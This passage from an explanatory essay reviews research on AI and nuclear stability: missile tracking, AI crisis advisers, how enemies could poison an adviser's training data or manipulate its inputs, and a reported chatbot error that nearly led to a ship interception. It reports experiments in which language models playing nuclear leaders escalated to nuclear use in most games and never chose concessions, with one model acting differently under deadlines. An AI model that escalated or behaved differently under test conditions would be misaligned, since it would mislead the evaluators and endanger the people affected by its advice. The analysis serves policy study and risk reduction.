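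Geist also thinks that AI would help the hider more than the finder. A state knows its own launchers better than its enemy does, so it can simulate an attack on them and see which decoys work. The attacker has to plan without knowing what the decoys will be. Lin agrees that it would be absurd to expect a state to do nothing while its missiles became vulnerable, and points out that air forces responded to radar with jamming and low flying. Another reviewer of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, in Insight Turkey, writes that Geist expects states to seek security by confusing their enemies' sensors, but complains that he wrote little about South Asia or the Middle East and made no specific proposals for arms control. The regional omission matters because a small country has less room to hide its launchers than Russia or China.

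Lin praised the book but made two qualifications. Geist's complexity argument applies to the worst case, and real battlefields may usually be easier. An approximate answer can also take far less computing than a perfect one, and may be good enough. For some problems, computer scientists can guarantee that an approximate answer is within a fixed factor, such as two, of the best possible one, but only if the designers' assumptions about the problem are right.

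These qualifications are strong for ordinary warfare but weaker for a disarming nuclear strike. An enemy that wants to hide will try to create hard cases, so a tracker's average performance is a poor guide to how it would perform in war. An attacker that destroyed 95 of 100 launchers would still face five nuclear missiles. Most leaders would find that unacceptable, though one convinced that war was coming anyway might prefer facing five to facing a hundred. CGSR notes that limiting damage in this way remains part of American strategy.

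Geist's later work also doesn't resolve the 2018 study's main concern. If he is right, no state can be certain that its tracker will find every launcher, but a frightened rival or an overconfident attacker may not believe this.

### Whether launchers and submarines can stay hidden

Other analysts think hiding will become much harder. Lin quotes Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, who warned in 2021 that sensors everywhere and the analysis of huge amounts of data could together expose mobile missiles and submarines. The scholar James Johnson argued the same year that AI could make the search faster and cheaper, and that conventional weapons could then destroy what it found.

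In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Horowitz (2026) writes that drones could watch launchers for long periods while algorithms combined their data with other intelligence almost in real time. But a disarming strike, Horowitz adds, requires an attacker to follow all the launchers across a large country at once, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they move, all while the enemy tries to hide them. Horowitz thinks so much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate.

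Tracking submarines raises different problems. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines as they pass, and the US Navy has sought to use AI to track them better than people can. But to follow a submarine across the open ocean, underwater drones would have to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time. They are small, have limited power and cannot easily send messages through water. Better algorithms would not remove these limits, and a navy would also need a very large number of sensors.

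Horowitz warned that the risk would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed. AI already has. In a 2017 survey he cited, the average AI researcher expected AI to take about 45 years to do mathematical research by itself, and even the more optimistic answers were around 15 years, but AI was doing such research by 2026. Batteries and underwater communications have not had a comparable breakthrough, so the case that submarines can stay hidden now depends more on physics than on the limits of AI.

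AI could also speed up the development of the sensors and weapons themselves. In the blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale argued that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike practical. This is a more serious challenge to the hider than faster data analysis, because it could weaken the physical limits that Horowitz relies on. But the hider could also use AI research to design better decoys and quieter submarines. The danger would be greatest if one side had a long lead and the other could not adapt its forces in time.

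RAND's more recent work favours the hider. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines hiding against finding, quantity against quality, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. It recommends that the American military make more use of deception. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes how AI could coordinate swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move real forces when no satellite is overhead.

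The report also says that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case quickly. Even a superintelligent AI could not analyse information it did not have. Geist made the same argument in his book, and RAND's list of his publications shows that he co-wrote the report, so the report is not independent support for his view. Its examples of deception come from conventional warfare, where a hider can tolerate losing some of its forces and a finder can succeed without locating them all.

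Horowitz thinks the most important question is how confident states are in their second-strike forces. A government that trusts its forces has little reason to take risks with AI, but one that expects to lose them may automate its early warning or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, as Russia is doing with Poseidon. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could be more tempted than states with safer arsenals. If fear of an AI tracker led a weaker state to entrust its weapons to unreliable machines, the tracker could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it never found a launcher.

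## Second example: AI that advises leaders in a nuclear crisis

The study's second example was a decision support system, software that gives information or advice to the people who make a decision. Geist and Lohn thought the United States was unlikely to hand control of its launchers or command systems to AI. But AI that only gave advice could affect whether a country went to war, how far it escalated and whether it launched nuclear weapons. Leaders already rely on computer simulations and data analysis, so AI advice would extend an existing practice.

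### How leaders might come to trust a machine

In 2017 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had just beaten the world champion at the board game Go. DeepMind was also working on AI to play StarCraft, a computer war game in which players manage supplies, build bases and choose among moves that are hard to list in advance. Both games are far simpler than nuclear war, but Geist and Lohn thought that by 2040 AI might play parts of military wargames better than any person. Commanders who had seen this would probably treat its suggestions as at least equal to those of human advisers.

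The forecast about games was reasonable, since DeepMind's AlphaStar reached StarCraft's highest league in 2019. But success in a wargame is limited evidence of good judgement in a war. A wargame's designers decide what each side wants and what counts as winning, and nobody can look these up in a real crisis. Geist and Lohn saw this difference between wargames and war as the main danger, because leaders might trust the machine more than its record justified.

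Some workshop participants were convinced that people would never let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine getting used to it. The split seemed to follow age. Geist and Lohn inferred that the people in charge by 2040 would be more comfortable with giving up some control, though they admitted that the evidence was anecdotal. National leaders also tend to be old. Trump, Xi and Putin were all over 70 when they met in November 2026. The generation that grew up with AI may therefore not be in charge by 2040, although it will supply many of the officers and analysts who brief the leaders.

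The Complacents, who doubted that AI could do such tasks, objected for a different reason. They thought judging escalation draws on so many kinds of information that a machine would have to be better than people at almost everything to be better at this. AI has since become much more general, which weakens this objection. But even if the Complacents were right, the danger would remain, because a leader could rely on an AI adviser that was worse than a human one.

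### How an enemy could subvert an adviser

AI usually learns from examples, but there has never been a nuclear exchange, and the only nuclear attacks were the American bombings of Japan in 1945. Developers would have to train an adviser on simulations, wargames and exercises. Geist and Lohn pointed out that human advisers have the same problem.

Nuclear war also differs from the everyday tasks that AI does well, such as planning a route, because the other side wants the system to fail. The study described three ways in which an enemy might cause this:

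- Hacking could alter the information that goes into the system, or alter its answer on the way to the screen.
- An enemy could corrupt the training data. It might not even need to break in, because it could behave misleadingly for long enough to set a false precedent.
- An enemy could manipulate the inputs of a finished system, for instance by moving forces or releasing statements in a pattern that led the system to the wrong conclusion.

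False precedents also mislead people. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in 1973, and Israeli analysts came to see such movements as routine. AI could make the problem worse if several agencies used the same system, since they would all make the same mistake.

As with attempts to fool a missile tracker, an enemy could rarely be sure that such a trick would work. This uncertainty should discourage a careful government, but Geist and Lohn worried that an overconfident one might believe it had found a pattern of missile launches that its rival's AI would classify as harmless. That government might then attack first, expecting no retaliation.

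The main danger with missile tracking was that a rival would overestimate the AI, but Geist and Lohn thought that with an AI adviser it was worse if the state using it did so. They wanted developers to test any such system rigorously, including by trying to trick it. But testers can only try the attacks they think of, and Geist and Lohn called imagining every attack an "impossibly tall order".

### Better warning and the danger of new systems

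An effective adviser could also make war less likely by reducing human error. The study's example was early warning. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. More reliable warning systems would make false alarms rarer, which would matter most in a crisis, when officials are more likely to believe them.

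Horowitz used the same incident to show how AI could make matters worse. Warning software would have to learn from simulated attacks, so it might fail in ways its designers had not foreseen. A government that trusted the software completely might cut the number of watch officers. Even if the officers stayed, a future Petrov might not question the alarm because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement or other evidence. AI warning is therefore easiest to justify as a second check that works independently of the existing sensors. Geist and Lohn also warned that an aggressive state with better warning might take more risks because it thought it could predict how its rival would respond.

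Workshop participants expected risk to peak just after AI gained a new capability, then fall as the system improved and its users learned its limits. Eventually it might make fewer mistakes than people. Horowitz described a similar cycle. During a "hype period", users trust a technology more than it deserves. Later there may be a "trust gap", when it works better than they believe. The goal is for their trust to match its performance.

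This is plausible for tools that people use often, but less so for an adviser on nuclear war. Its users could learn from exercises and minor crises, but they could not check its advice against the outcomes of past nuclear wars. Developers also replace AI models frequently, and each new model could make unfamiliar errors at first. The study assumed that states might have time to refine the technology in peacetime before deploying it, but a state that feared falling behind might not wait.

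### Sharing the adviser with the enemy

The study's most optimistic proposal was for rivals to share the algorithms behind their AI advisers, so that each side could see what would lead the other's AI to recommend escalation. Geist and Lohn suggested that this might ease fears and make miscalculation "nearly impossible".

They themselves raised two objections to sharing the algorithm. A rival that knew the exact threshold for escalation could do anything just short of it, and could also study the algorithm for ways to trick it. Their answer drew on Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. An enemy might steal the algorithm anyway, so developers should build it to withstand disclosure. If the developers succeeded, sharing it would add little risk.

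This answer is weak because it requires a level of security that the study elsewhere describes as impossible to guarantee. Kerckhoffs's principle works for encryption because users keep a key secret even when everybody knows the method. An AI adviser has no obvious equivalent of that key. Sharing the adviser would also remove one of the defender's main protections, because the enemy could test ways to trick it on an exact copy.

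Even if the algorithm were secure, sharing it would remove doubt about what would trigger retaliation, and deterrence often benefits from some doubt. A rival would also have no easy way to confirm that the shared version was the one in use, or that the leaders would follow its advice. Sharing only how states test such systems and which decisions they reserve for people would carry fewer of these risks.

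### Perimetr and automatic launch

The Soviet Perimetr system falls between an adviser and a machine that launches missiles. According to most accounts that Horowitz cites, if Perimetr detected a nuclear attack, it would notify the Soviet General Staff and wait for an answer. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to attack. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Geist and Lohn write that Russian media have reported that it still exists and uses some kind of AI.

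Unlike the fully automatic "Dead Hand", Perimetr kept a person in the launch chain. But the system would have determined when that person received the authority to launch, and an officer cut off from Moscow might have had little other information. An AI adviser would have no launch authority, but it could influence leaders much earlier, while they were still judging whether an attack was likely.

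Geist and Lohn thought neither superpower had wanted computers to make launch decisions. Leaders wanted to keep that power, and automatic retaliation could not help them manage a crisis or force an enemy to back down. But advice leaves the leader in charge and is useful at every stage of a crisis, so there is good reason to expect AI advisers to spread even if automatic launch does not.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

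In 2018 nobody could ask an AI system to reason about a nuclear crisis in ordinary language. Researchers have since run several such experiments with large language models, the kind of AI behind modern chatbots. The most detailed, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

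Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of these options. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent did not know the change was accidental.

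At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Strategic weapons, which threaten the enemy's homeland, were a clearer limit for the models:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
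| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule escalated its less extreme choices. No model picked one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear threats and attacks only 25 percent of the time.

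GPT-5.2's behaviour changed with the time limit. In games without a deadline, it was usually restrained and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75 percent. A developer that tested such a model only in crises without a deadline would be misled about how it acts under pressure. Opponents that had come to predict the model's restraint also exploited it, which is relevant to the idea of sharing an algorithm.

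These results do not show that AI would start a nuclear war. Payne called the scenarios deliberately artificial, and the instructions encouraged some of the aggression. One leader had a risk-tolerant character, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. The games with deadlines also had different plots from the others, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The tournament had only 21 games and no human players for comparison. An earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

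The greatest limitation for the 2018 study's argument is that Payne's models played leaders rather than advisers. A leader can reject an adviser's reckless proposals, but an adviser that never suggested a concession could still make war more likely, because leaders choose among the options that reach them. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare people's decisions with and without AI advice.

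### The false report about a Chinese ship

An incident in spring 2026 gave some evidence of how people treat AI's conclusions in practice. During the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that wrongly said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

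An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a summary of CNN's story. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI to help write up this answer in the military's usual report format, which apparently made it look like conventional analysis.

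The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air. According to the CNN passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation. They discovered the mistake and called off the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war", but this was a personal judgement. Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious provocation, though China might have responded with protests rather than force. The story does not suggest that anyone considered using nuclear weapons, or that an enemy had tricked the chatbot.

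The incident supports the study's central claim that AI can influence military action without controlling a weapon. It also suggests that misplaced trust in AI can arise less deliberately than Geist and Lohn expected. They imagined an AI would first prove itself in wargames and commanders would then choose to rely on it. In this case one analyst used a chatbot, and the people who acted on the report may not have known that AI had helped write it. A leader who refused to consult AI could be misled in the same way.

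People caught the error, which is a point in favour of human oversight. But they had time to check because a ship moves slowly, while leaders deciding whether to launch under attack would have only minutes. However, a nuclear warning would probably receive much more scrutiny than a report about one ship, and it would come from dedicated sensors rather than a chatbot.

Poor intelligence also predates AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, said that bad officers had always failed to explain or question where their data came from. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, quotes her as adding that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources. Keating also cites a report that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender,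 an AI system that selected targets in Gaza, even though the system was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. A person approved each decision, but approval does little good if that person does not examine the evidence.

### Promises of human control

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In July 2022, Britain, France and the United States set out shared principles for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The US Nuclear Posture Review that October committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop, meaning a person must make or approve a decision before a system acts on it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz lists the United States, Britain, France and China, but not Russia, as having said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions.

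Such promises are useful against anything like the Dead Hand. Keating objects that they do not stop people from making terrible decisions with AI's help. The American policy partly addresses this, because it covers actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out. But there was also a human in the loop at every stage in the case of the Chinese ship, where the analyst asked the question and circulated the answer, and officers planned the operation.

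A stronger promise would have to say what the human must do. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) called for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. States could, for example, require analysts to label conclusions from AI and check them against the original evidence before anyone acts. CNN found that the US military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying information from AI. Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in November 2026. That dialogue could take up such measures, but rivals would struggle to confirm that the others followed them. Sceptics of AI arms control at the workshops had foreseen this kind of difficulty.

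Horowitz suggests starting with less demanding measures. The US State Department first issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023, and sixty countries have endorsed it. He also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. It would give states a forum for sharing information about such systems, so they would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

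Horowitz is also less worried than the Alarmists about how quickly AI will enter nuclear command. Armed forces are often conservative about new technology, and the danger of a nuclear accident gives them a strong reason to be careful. He acknowledges that there is little evidence yet of how militaries will use AI in their nuclear systems.

His argument is convincing for launch systems, which governments control tightly and change slowly, but less so for the intelligence leaders receive. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy to become an "AI-first" force, with AI in intelligence and in decision support for military campaigns. Many organisations within the military now choose their own AI tools and safety procedures. An error that began in one of them could still reach the president in an ordinary briefing, even if nuclear command were cautious about AI.
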